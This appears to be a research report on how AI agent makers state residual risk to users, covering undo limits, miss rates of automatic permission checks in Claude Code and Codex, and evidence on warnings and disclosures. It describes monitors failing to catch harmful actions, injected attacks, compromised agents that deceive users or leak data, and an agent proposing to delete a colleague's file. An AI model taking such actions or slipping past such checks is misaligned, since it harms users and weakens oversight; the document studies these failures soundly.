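| Anthropic, Auto mode announcement (August 7, updated October 22, 2026) | Mainly technical examples | In part | Miss rates from tests, not from ordinary use | Review high-stakes changes | Company website, with a one-time notice in Claude Code |
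| OpenAI, cloud browser (about October 2026) | Bookings, payments | In general terms | None | Check important steps | Help article, with a question in the chat |
| Google, Gemini Spark (undated) | Lists actions that need confirmation, but not as hard to undo | In general terms | None | Supervise closely | Help article, with confirmation requests |
| Google, Chrome auto browse (undated) | Purchases, as a possible error | Yes, it may buy without permission | None | Monitor closely | Help article, with confirmation requests |
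| Microsoft, Windows agentic features (October 16, updated December 5, 2025) | None | In part | None | Understand the risks, limit folder access | Help article, with a general warning at switch-on |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advise users to watch the agent, but one selling point of these products is that users don't have to. Anthropic invites Cowork users to step away and come back to finished work. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT can keep going after the user closes the computer, and Google lets Spark run scheduled tasks in the background. Users can't supervise an agent while they are away, so advice that works in their absence is more useful, such as keeping a backup or not scheduling tasks that send messages.

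### What an audit of 30 agents found

The AI Agent Index is the most thorough independent audit of what agent makers disclose. Its latest edition, published in February 2026, describes 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 45 points for each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat-based agents, at 44%.

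Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging".

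Some of the gaps concern what users need to know during a task. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Users of Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, couldn't easily step in once a task had started.

These counts cover only what the researchers could find, so they may miss safety tests that a company ran but never published. The researchers didn't test the products themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The results are also out of date, because OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default.

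A good result in the Index also doesn't mean users know what they need to. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety points, but much of this is in technical documents that few users will open. Staufer and colleagues recorded whether an agent asks for approval and whether users can stop it, but the categories they describe don't include whether users can undo its actions. A company could therefore fill in every safety entry without telling anyone that its checkpoints don't cover terminal commands.

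## How can the remaining risk be stated so that people understand it?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how many harmful actions their automatic checks let through, but neither company gives users a figure on its main safety page. The published results would be hard to pass on because they range from under 1% to over 90% depending on the test, and the project manager can't tell from a miss rate alone how likely the job is to go wrong. Research on medicines, climate reports and official statistics offers some guidance on wording, though it wasn't about AI agents.

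### Words such as "unlikely"

If a company tells the manager that the agent is "unlikely" to delete anything important, that is only a little more informative than Anthropic's "non-zero". According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, researchers usually treat "unlikely" as a probability of 30% or less.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, tried to solve this problem by giving each of seven phrases a fixed range of probabilities. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues then studied how people read the phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people consistently took low probabilities to be higher than the panel meant, and high ones to be lower. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in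 Scientific Assessments* says that showing people the table of definitions helped only slightly. "Very unlikely" might therefore make a rare accident sound more common than it is, and a definition on a separate help page probably wouldn't correct the impression.

Experts also disagree about what these words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Forecast users' readings of the word ranged from below 10% to 100%. Some forecasters may have given low numbers because even a 10% chance is high for an avalanche. Similarly, an engineer who writes warnings for an agent may consider a 1% chance of losing a folder high enough to call "likely", while the manager reads "likely" in its everyday sense.

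A sentence about the risk can give the number beside the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and points out that people often ignore separate guidelines on what the words mean.

### Counts and facts boxes

A percentage can mislead a reader who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. If the manager reads that a check "misses 17%", they may think that 17% of jobs go wrong, when the check misses 17% of harmful actions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people understand such conditional percentages better as counts from a single group, such as 3 in 1,000.

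Anthropic reports, for example, that its check missed 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The check would stop about eight of the harmful actions and miss two. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. Few people would work that out from the percentages, but it affects how the manager should react when the agent reports a block.

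Medicine has a more developed format, the Drug Facts Box. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed this one-page table, which sets a drug's benefits beside its harms in numbers. For aducanumab, the box shows that the two main trials together found no meaningful advantage over a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling or bleeding. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin coauthored, reports that people who received the box in randomized trials understood more and made better-informed choices than people who received standard information.

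The evidence for such boxes is encouraging but fairly limited. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, only two small randomized trials were eligible for a guideline on health information. Both favoured fact boxes, but the guideline made no clear recommendation. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* compared the standard leaflet with a facts box, a facts box with reading instructions, and a plain narrative with numbers. The alternatives improved understanding, which suggests that a table may not be essential if the numbers are included.

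For agents, the comparison is probably the most useful feature to borrow. A manager who sees only the check's miss rate may compare the check with a perfect one, which isn't available. The manager needs to know how often jobs go wrong with the check and without it.

### What admitting uncertainty costs

A company may hesitate to publish a range such as "9% to 30%" because it looks as if the company doesn't know its own product. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

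In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement lowered this trust by a statistically significant amount. It also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not.

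Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. On the BBC site, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9% and others saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain but didn't trust it measurably less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

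If this carries over to agents, vague admissions such as "Claude can make mistakes" may be the worst choice for both the company and the user, because they reduce trust more than a range does and contain less information. But people may not judge a company describing its own product the way they judge a statistics office. Also, these experiments measured trust, and someone can trust a figure without acting on it.

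A range may not convey how uncertain a number is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed. The manager might likewise read "9% to 30%" without noticing that the upper figure is more than three times the lower one. It would help to add that the range is this wide because the test had only 52 cases.

### One check, several miss rates

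The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases. In its March 2026 account of Claude Code's Auto mode, Anthropic describes them as real actions from its employees' sessions that an employee had refused or that were later found to be harmful. About nine of the 52 were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.4% to 29.7% (using the Wilson method). The false-alarm rate is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by the agent).

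That range accounts for the chance error in a small sample but not for the way Anthropic found the cases. A harmful action that nobody noticed couldn't get into the set, and such actions may also be harder for an automatic check to detect.

The miss rate also partly reflects a choice to interrupt users less often. The check's fast first pass, used alone, missed 6.6% of the harmful actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic could offer cautious users a stricter setting, but it would block many more harmless actions.

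Other tests of the same product gave very different results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with deliberately unclear limits, such as cancelling "my stale job" for a certain ticket when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, which Auto mode allows without running the check. The check was run on the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

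By contrast, in Anthropic's own later study with paid testers, from August 2026, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. An obviously dangerous command is easier to recognise than one that looks reasonable but affects a colleague's files. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so 1,053 may overstate how much the test covered.

The 7% figure comes from artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. The check initially missed 12% of them. Anthropic strengthened it using some of the attacks it had missed, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If these unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new miss rate would be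 just under 8%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation of the high figures. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The checks wrongly approved 13 of 24 actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only their own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the check approved it.

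When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate for the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code, and 20% to 26% for Codex over two runs. The agents then redid the tasks from the start with the rules included, and in 384 runs none proposed an action outside the rules. The manager can apply this by writing "Delete only duplicates that I created, and only in this folder" instead of "Tidy up". Adding rules probably won't work quite as well in an office, because Yang, Zhou and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, and a real user may not think of every rule that matters.

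Clear rules also didn't prevent every error. In one Codex run, the check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and still approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned reversibility, limited scope or small scale. A check that wrongly concludes the user can undo an action may therefore approve it.

Chance also affects the measured miss rate. Claude Code's check judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, then 10, then 16. With so few cases, a company could report a miss rate of 42% or 67% without changing anything.

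OpenAI's figures depend heavily on which harms count. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex's check caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted. It caught 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions had misled the agent, but only 90.2% counting destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the check mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block. A user worried about losing files would still want the 90.2% figure.

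| Test | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 (Codex) | Artificial cases of doing too much | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
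| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks, after strengthening the check | 7% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026 (Claude Code) | 24 actions on ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026 (Claude Code) | The same 24 actions, with the rules stated | 8% |

The 17% figure seems the best starting point for a public statement about Auto mode because it is based on real work. It should appear with its range and a warning that the check performs much worse when instructions are vague. Even then, the figure comes from programmers at Anthropic in early 2026, and both the product and its users have changed since.

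### From misses to harm

The remaining risk depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful and how often the check misses it. With the same check, a user whose agent attempts harm in one action in 100 faces a hundred times the risk of a user whose agent does so in one action in 10,000.

Trębacz and colleagues come closest to giving a figure for harmful attempts, with an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. The check reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. If all seven were harmful and the check catches nine in ten, the agent made about eight harmful attempts and fewer than one got through.

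However, some of the seven may have been false alarms, and OpenAI calls the example illustrative and notes that the proportions vary with the setting. More importantly for the manager, the check did not evaluate the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite the files it is working on. OpenAI lists this limit in its documentation, explaining that the check evaluates only requests to cross a boundary.

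Researchers can instead count how many tasks end in harm, which combines attempts and misses in a single figure. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for 682 coding tasks that each contained a hazard. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without an approval step and in 14.8% with Auto mode. In a facts box, this would become: "Out of 100 jobs with a hidden hazard, about 20 ended in harm without the check and 15 with it."

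Anthropic couldn't use that sentence for its own product. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the check, and they ran the no-approval tasks in different software. They also chose hazardous tasks, so the figures don't measure the risk in ordinary ones. In a second set of 102 dangerous tasks, the harmful action was inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks without approval and 62.7% with Auto mode. The check covers the command but not what the program will do, so "run the migration" looks the same whether or not the program also deletes three tables.

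### How many steps in a task can't be undone?

Irreversible actions at least have a measured rate. Anthropic found that they made up 0.8% of tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. At that rate, if the manager's job takes 200 calls, an average of 200 × 0.008, or 1.6, will be irreversible. Each call has a 99.2% chance of not being irreversible, so if the calls are independent, the chance that none of the 200 is irreversible is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. The job therefore has about an 80% chance of including at least one step that can't be undone.

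The independence assumption is rough because irreversible calls tend to cluster in the same task. An agent that emails eight clients may make eight such calls within a minute. The average could still be 1.6 calls per task if one task in five had eight irreversible calls and the rest had none.

Tasks also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Suppose half of all 200-call tasks are pure file editing with no irreversible calls, and the other half have them at twice the average rate. The average is still 1.6, but the share of tasks with at least one irreversible call drops from 80% to about 48%. The manager's job includes an email by design, so its chance of an irreversible call is close to 100%.

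Anthropic's sampling makes the 0.8% harder to apply to office work. The researchers sampled single calls instead of whole tasks, so an agent that makes 500 small edits counts far more than one that sends a single message. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and some came from tests with no real-world effects. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the data behind Claude's labels by hand. If Claude wrongly marked even one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.8%.

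An irreversible call isn't necessarily harmful, either. Estimating the harm requires knowing what share of irreversible calls are mistakes, and nobody has published that figure. If it were one in 100, then 1,000 tasks of 200 calls each would contain about 16 irreversible mistakes. If the check caught these at the same rate as in Anthropic's 52 cases, about three would get through, but it may do worse on an email that is harmful only because it has the wrong attachment.

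"Three in 1,000" would be an ideal figure for the manager, but it depends on the one in 100, which is invented. Until someone measures the real rate, a company could honestly tell users: "A long job will often include something you can't undo, such as sending an email. Our automatic check let through about 9 of 52 harmful actions in one test, so look over anything important before it goes out."

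## Are standing notices read, or ignored like boilerplate?

Even a well-worded statement of risk helps only if the project manager sees it. The easiest place to put one is a standing notice. Software companies have presented licences and privacy policies this way for decades, and researchers have measured how many people read them.

### How few people open the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, using browsing records rather than people's own accounts of what they read. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Bakos and colleagues found the same rate in a 2009 draft covering fewer companies, even though they counted anyone who had the licence open for at least one second.

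Other estimates are higher. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research organisation, estimates that from under 1% to about 20% of people open terms or privacy policies. Reading is uncommon even among people who know the risks. The Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in which fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. According to *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, the software company PC Pitstop once hid a reward offer in its licence, and four months passed before a user noticed the clause and claimed the $1,000.

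Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should take about 30 minutes to read. Readers spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should take 16 minutes. The terms included a clause, quoted by the blogger Jeff Sovern, in which users agreed to give the network their first-born child. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of participants missed the "gotcha" clauses.

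The students lost little by skipping NameDrop's terms, because the network was imaginary and no court would enforce the clause about their children. A manager who misses a line about terminal commands could lose a real archive. They might read more carefully if they knew that, but they would have to read the notice to find out. Anthropic's safety page for Cowork is also easier to miss than NameDrop's terms, because users can start work without seeing it.

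Making the link to a notice more prominent may not lead many more people to read it. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that the prominence of a software licence had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of somewhat suspicious products such as freeware. They suggest that people may reasonably rely on larger companies' reputations instead. If so, users may be least likely to check notices from companies they already know, such as Google and Microsoft.

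### The argument against mandated disclosure

Law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that these results are typical. They reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other areas where the law requires one party to inform another, and concluded that such requirements regularly fail. Where the requirements do seem to work, they found that the costs generally exceed the benefits.

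Their main explanation is that a disclosure needs "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" to succeed. For an agent, lawmakers would first have to choose the right facts to disclose. The company would then have to state them correctly and keep them up to date. Anthropic's *Get started* guide already fails to do this for deletion prompts. Finally, the manager would have to open the notice, understand it, remember it when handing over a task, and act differently as a result.

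The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 20% of users open a notice, half of those understand it, half of those remember it at the right time, and half of those change what they delegate. The notice then affects 2.5% of users. If only 0.2% open it, as with software licences, it affects one user in 4,000. These fractions are invented, apart from the opening rates, but even if everyone who opened the notice changed what they delegate, a 0.2% opening rate would limit its effect to one user in 500.

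Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard, pre-packaged disclosures that lawmakers require for everyone. They don't deny that information can help people decide. A help page about agent risks is much like these disclosures even when no law requires it, because the company writes it before it knows what the manager will ask for. A message that this particular email will go to a client is less like them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar put the case more strongly and wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

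Unread text can also affect people later. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of how people respond to contracts that a seller obtained by fraud. Clauses that people hadn't read when they signed still had a significant psychological effect on them, to their detriment, once they discovered the deception. Similarly, a manager who loses files might decide not to complain after finding Anthropic's statement that users are responsible for everything Claude does, even though they found it too late for it to make them more careful.

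### Would plainer wording help?

If people skip notices because they are long and dull, making them short and clear should help. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested this in a survey experiment. It tried the "best practice" techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for privacy notices, as well as a simpler warning box that listed only the practices people would least expect. The experiment measured whether respondents understood the practices better and whether they became less willing to reveal personal information.

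None of the techniques affected either. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such disclosures don't work, so readers might suspect the researchers of finding what they wanted to find. The researchers anticipated this and sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting the data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

The warning box is the most relevant part of the experiment for agents because it closely resembles what a careful company might write. Such a company might warn that "Rewind does not restore files that the agent changed with terminal commands," which is short and covers something users wouldn't expect. The experiment gives reason to doubt that putting this sentence in a box on a start-up screen would have much effect.

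This finding seems to conflict with other research on wording. The Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier work in which better presentation of terms improved comprehension, as Drug Facts Boxes did for medicines. One likely explanation is that people choosing a medicine want to know what it does, while people answering an online survey want to get to the next screen. The manager who wants a tidy folder is probably more like the survey respondents.

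Agent notices also have an advantage over privacy notices because they are easier to act on. Someone who dislikes a privacy notice can often do little except withhold the information or leave, but a user who learns that rewind doesn't cover terminal commands can copy the folder first and then use the agent as planned. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result doesn't rule out that people would respond to a warning if the precaution were this easy.

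*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes letting companies enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they put it in a warning box with a standard border supplied by the government. They would have to keep ordinary terms out of the box and list the terms inside it in order of importance to consumers. This would stop a company from hiding the exception for computer use under ten harmless statements, but it would help only people who look at the box.

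### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Defenders of standard contracts reply that most people don't need to read them. Suppose a third of customers read the terms and refuse bad ones. If the seller can't tell who these customers are, it has to offer everyone decent terms or lose a third of its sales. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this case, now known as the informed minority argument, in 1979, and the one-third figure comes from their worked example. Bakos and colleagues set out to test the argument.

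That example would need more than a hundred times as many readers as one or two in 1,000. If every reader left, a company with a million customers would lose at most about 2,000. In the 2009 draft, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one term that buyers want, maintenance and support. They concluded that the company would be better off losing all its readers than offering the term, and that this would probably hold even with ten or a hundred times as many readers. Marotta-Wurgler's results weaken the argument further, since shoppers who read a licence were just as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided.

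However, a published notice can affect people who never open it, and browsing records don't capture this. A journalist can read a warning and pass it on to thousands of people, as Windows Report did when it quoted Microsoft's warning about agents. The AI Agent Index lets people compare 30 products without reading 30 sets of documents. An IT department can read the terms for a whole company, and it may have enough money at stake to ask for changes.

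There is some indirect evidence of this kind of pressure. Bakos and colleagues cite an analysis of 647 software licences. Almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but some were less harsh than the law allowed. *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that cloud computing companies described their data security more extensively than other companies did, and that market forces seemed to shape privacy policies as much as regulation did. Bakos and colleagues also point out that a company may treat its customers well to protect its reputation, whether or not anyone reads the contract.

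Careful company buyers may protect only themselves, though. The informed minority argument assumes that a seller can't treat readers and non-readers differently, but agent companies can fairly easily separate them by offering different plans. For example, Anthropic's switch to Auto mode mostly left out companies on Enterprise plans. Anthropic may have had other reasons for this, but it shows that a manager on a cheaper plan won't necessarily get the same settings as a large customer.

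So publishing undo limits and miss rates seems worthwhile even if few users open the page, because reviewers can't otherwise compare products on them. But the market benefits only over months or years, and publishing these facts won't stop the manager from delegating the wrong email today.

### Short warnings about concrete hazards

A warning label on a bottle of drain cleaner describes one danger and can explain how to avoid it, so people may treat it quite differently from a contract. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined 79 comparisons from 12 experiments and three quasi-experiments (studies without full random assignment). Warnings increased compliance by 15.7% on average compared with no warning. In a third of the comparisons, however, the warning had no effect or people behaved less safely.

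*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) analysed a much larger set of 243 results from 66 articles. It separated labels that tell people how to use a product safely from labels that urge them to use less of it or stop. The correlation between seeing a label and behaving as it advised was 0.39 for safe use and 0.18 for cutting down or stopping. If half of all people complied overall, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% of those who saw a label complied, compared with 30% of those who didn't. For 0.18, the figures would be 59% and 41%.

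An agent notice can give advice about safe use, such as "Keep a backup of this folder", or advice that would mean giving up part of what people wanted the product for, such as "don't let the agent send email". If the pattern holds for agent notices, the advice about backups should be more effective. Labels about safe use also affected people's behaviour (0.39) more than their judgments (0.21). People may follow a simple instruction without changing their minds about how dangerous the product is, so a notice might work even if users couldn't repeat the miss rate afterwards.

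People are also more likely to heed a warning when doing so is convenient. In a 1989 experiment by Wogalter and colleagues, a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people had almost no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. Anthropic advises users to keep backups, which leaves them to work out how. An agent company could make this easier by putting a "copy this folder first" button next to the warning.

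Naming the harm also helps. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which warnings about specific health harms generally worked better than warnings about addiction. The outcomes in its title are interest and intentions, which people don't always act on. The studies covered 22,549 participants. According to UNC Hussman's account of the same research, some tested the warnings without a package or advertisement around them, which makes a warning much harder to overlook than it would be in a shop.

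Brevity alone doesn't seem to make a notice effective. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from the disclaimers that governments require in advertisements. "Claude can make mistakes" is more like those disclaimers than like a warning on drain cleaner, because it doesn't identify the danger or a precaution.

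### Three kinds of notice in one agent study

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing standing notices on people using agents. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, comparing taxi fares or answering email. In every task, the agent had been compromised so that it deceived the user or leaked private information. They asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

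Each participant got one of three kinds of notice. The first was a disclaimer shown once at the start. The second was a reminder beside every reply from the agent, with an icon and a short warning. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output looked suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

| Notice | Group size in the text | Group size in the results tables | Noticed something wrong |
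|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer noticed it, even though they were being paid to follow instructions. That is still over a hundred times the share of shoppers who open a software licence, so a start-up screen probably reaches more people than a link.

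The two sets of group sizes can't both be right, and the results fit the uneven sizes better. The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. If 183 people each did three tasks, 47 of the 549 tasks is 8.6%, but no whole number of people out of 183 or 101 gives that percentage. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something.

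Li and colleagues say random assignment produced balanced groups, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people, which makes the comparison harder to trust. If they recruited some of the disclaimer group separately, differences between the people could explain part of the gap. The difference between the reminder and the alert is also small, at 36 tasks against 45 out of 180 each, and could easily be chance. The data therefore support the claim that a one-time disclaimer does worse than a notice that appears during the work, but they don't show that the notice has to interrupt.

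They also don't show that the disclaimer was useless. Every participant got some kind of warning, so the 8.6% can't be compared with a result for people who got none.

Apart from interrupting people, the alert had the advantage of appearing only when something looked wrong, so its appearance was a clue. A warning about an undo limit would lack that advantage. The product can easily trigger one whenever the agent is about to send an email, but most emails will be fine, and the user would still have to work out whether this one is.

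In a task where the agent wrote cover letters, participants noticed a problem 6.3% of the time with the disclaimer and 40% with the alert. In the email task, the figures were 9.3% and 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that people can check a letter's format quickly but need more effort to judge an email. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly, only about 20 did each task, so 15% would be three people.

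Technical knowledge didn't seem to help either. With the disclaimer, participants with advanced technical skills noticed a problem in 6.8% of tasks, and the others in 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", though a difference of this size could be due to chance. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that expert users will catch what ordinary users miss.

Li and colleagues also argue that people recognise when tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the deception in a medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, the researchers describe the manipulation before asking how serious it is. If they did the same for the medical task, the rating shows what participants thought after being told about the deception, and participants may not have been aware of the risk while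 they worked.

For undo limits, the study's biggest gap is that it measured whether participants could spot an agent that was deceiving them. A manager can know that an email is permanent without suspecting the agent of anything. A user might also understand the warning and send the email anyway, and some participants trusted the agent more after a warning. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so the reminder was still fairly new when they ended. A manager who has seen the same icon beside every reply for a month may no longer notice it.

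## Do warnings at the moment of action work better?

A warning at the moment of action avoids the main weakness of a standing notice. The agent waits for an answer, so the project manager doesn't have to find a help page or remember it a week later. But people can answer a prompt without reading it. In Li and colleagues' study, an interrupting alert did better than a disclaimer at the start, but the sessions were short, and a manager may see such prompts every working day.

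### From warning to behaviour

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist who studies warnings, helped develop a model of the steps between a warning and what people do about it. In Wogalter's (2002) version, a source sends the warning through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act before their behaviour changes. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) Approach to Warning Effectiveness in the Workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) applies the model to workplaces and divides noticing into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there long enough to take in the information. The warning fails if the process stops at any stage.

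Suppose the agent is about to email the client and asks, "Send this email with one attachment? You can't take it back." For the warning to work, the manager has to read it and understand that the email will leave the company. They also have to believe that the attachment could be the wrong one, and care enough to open it when a meeting starts in two minutes. Good timing helps the manager notice and understand the warning, but it does little if they assume the agent has already checked the attachment.

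Repetition can make a warning fail at several stages. After forty correct emails, the prompt looks familiar and the manager stops reading it. By then the manager also has decent evidence that the agent gets emails right, and opening attachments has never turned up a mistake. The cause matters because a new colour might get someone who has stopped looking to notice the prompt again, but it won't persuade someone who has learned from experience that the warning is nearly always irrelevant.

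### How quickly people stop looking

Brain scans suggest that people pay less attention to a warning from the second time they see it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically on the second viewing and fell further after that. Activity fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

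Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tested whether people go on to do something unsafe, which a scanner can't show. For three weeks, 102 students chose three apps each weekday to install on their own phones and review. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, including "Delete your photos" and "Charge purchases to your credit card", and had quizzed them to check that they knew the list. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing course credit.

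At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. They had seen fewer than five permission lists a day on average, while many agent users see more prompts than that in an hour. Only about a third of the lists contained a risky item.

The students probably still remembered the rule and cared about it. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. A change of appearance helped, which also suggests that the problem was inattention. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but in a separate five-day brain-scan experiment this recovery didn't make up for the overall decline.

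Users can be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a single security warning after their first picture, while others saw it after dismissing 14 routine notices about their score. One of the warnings tested, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like the score notices. The odds in the paper imply that about 25% of people accepted this request when it came first, and about 46% did after the routine notices.

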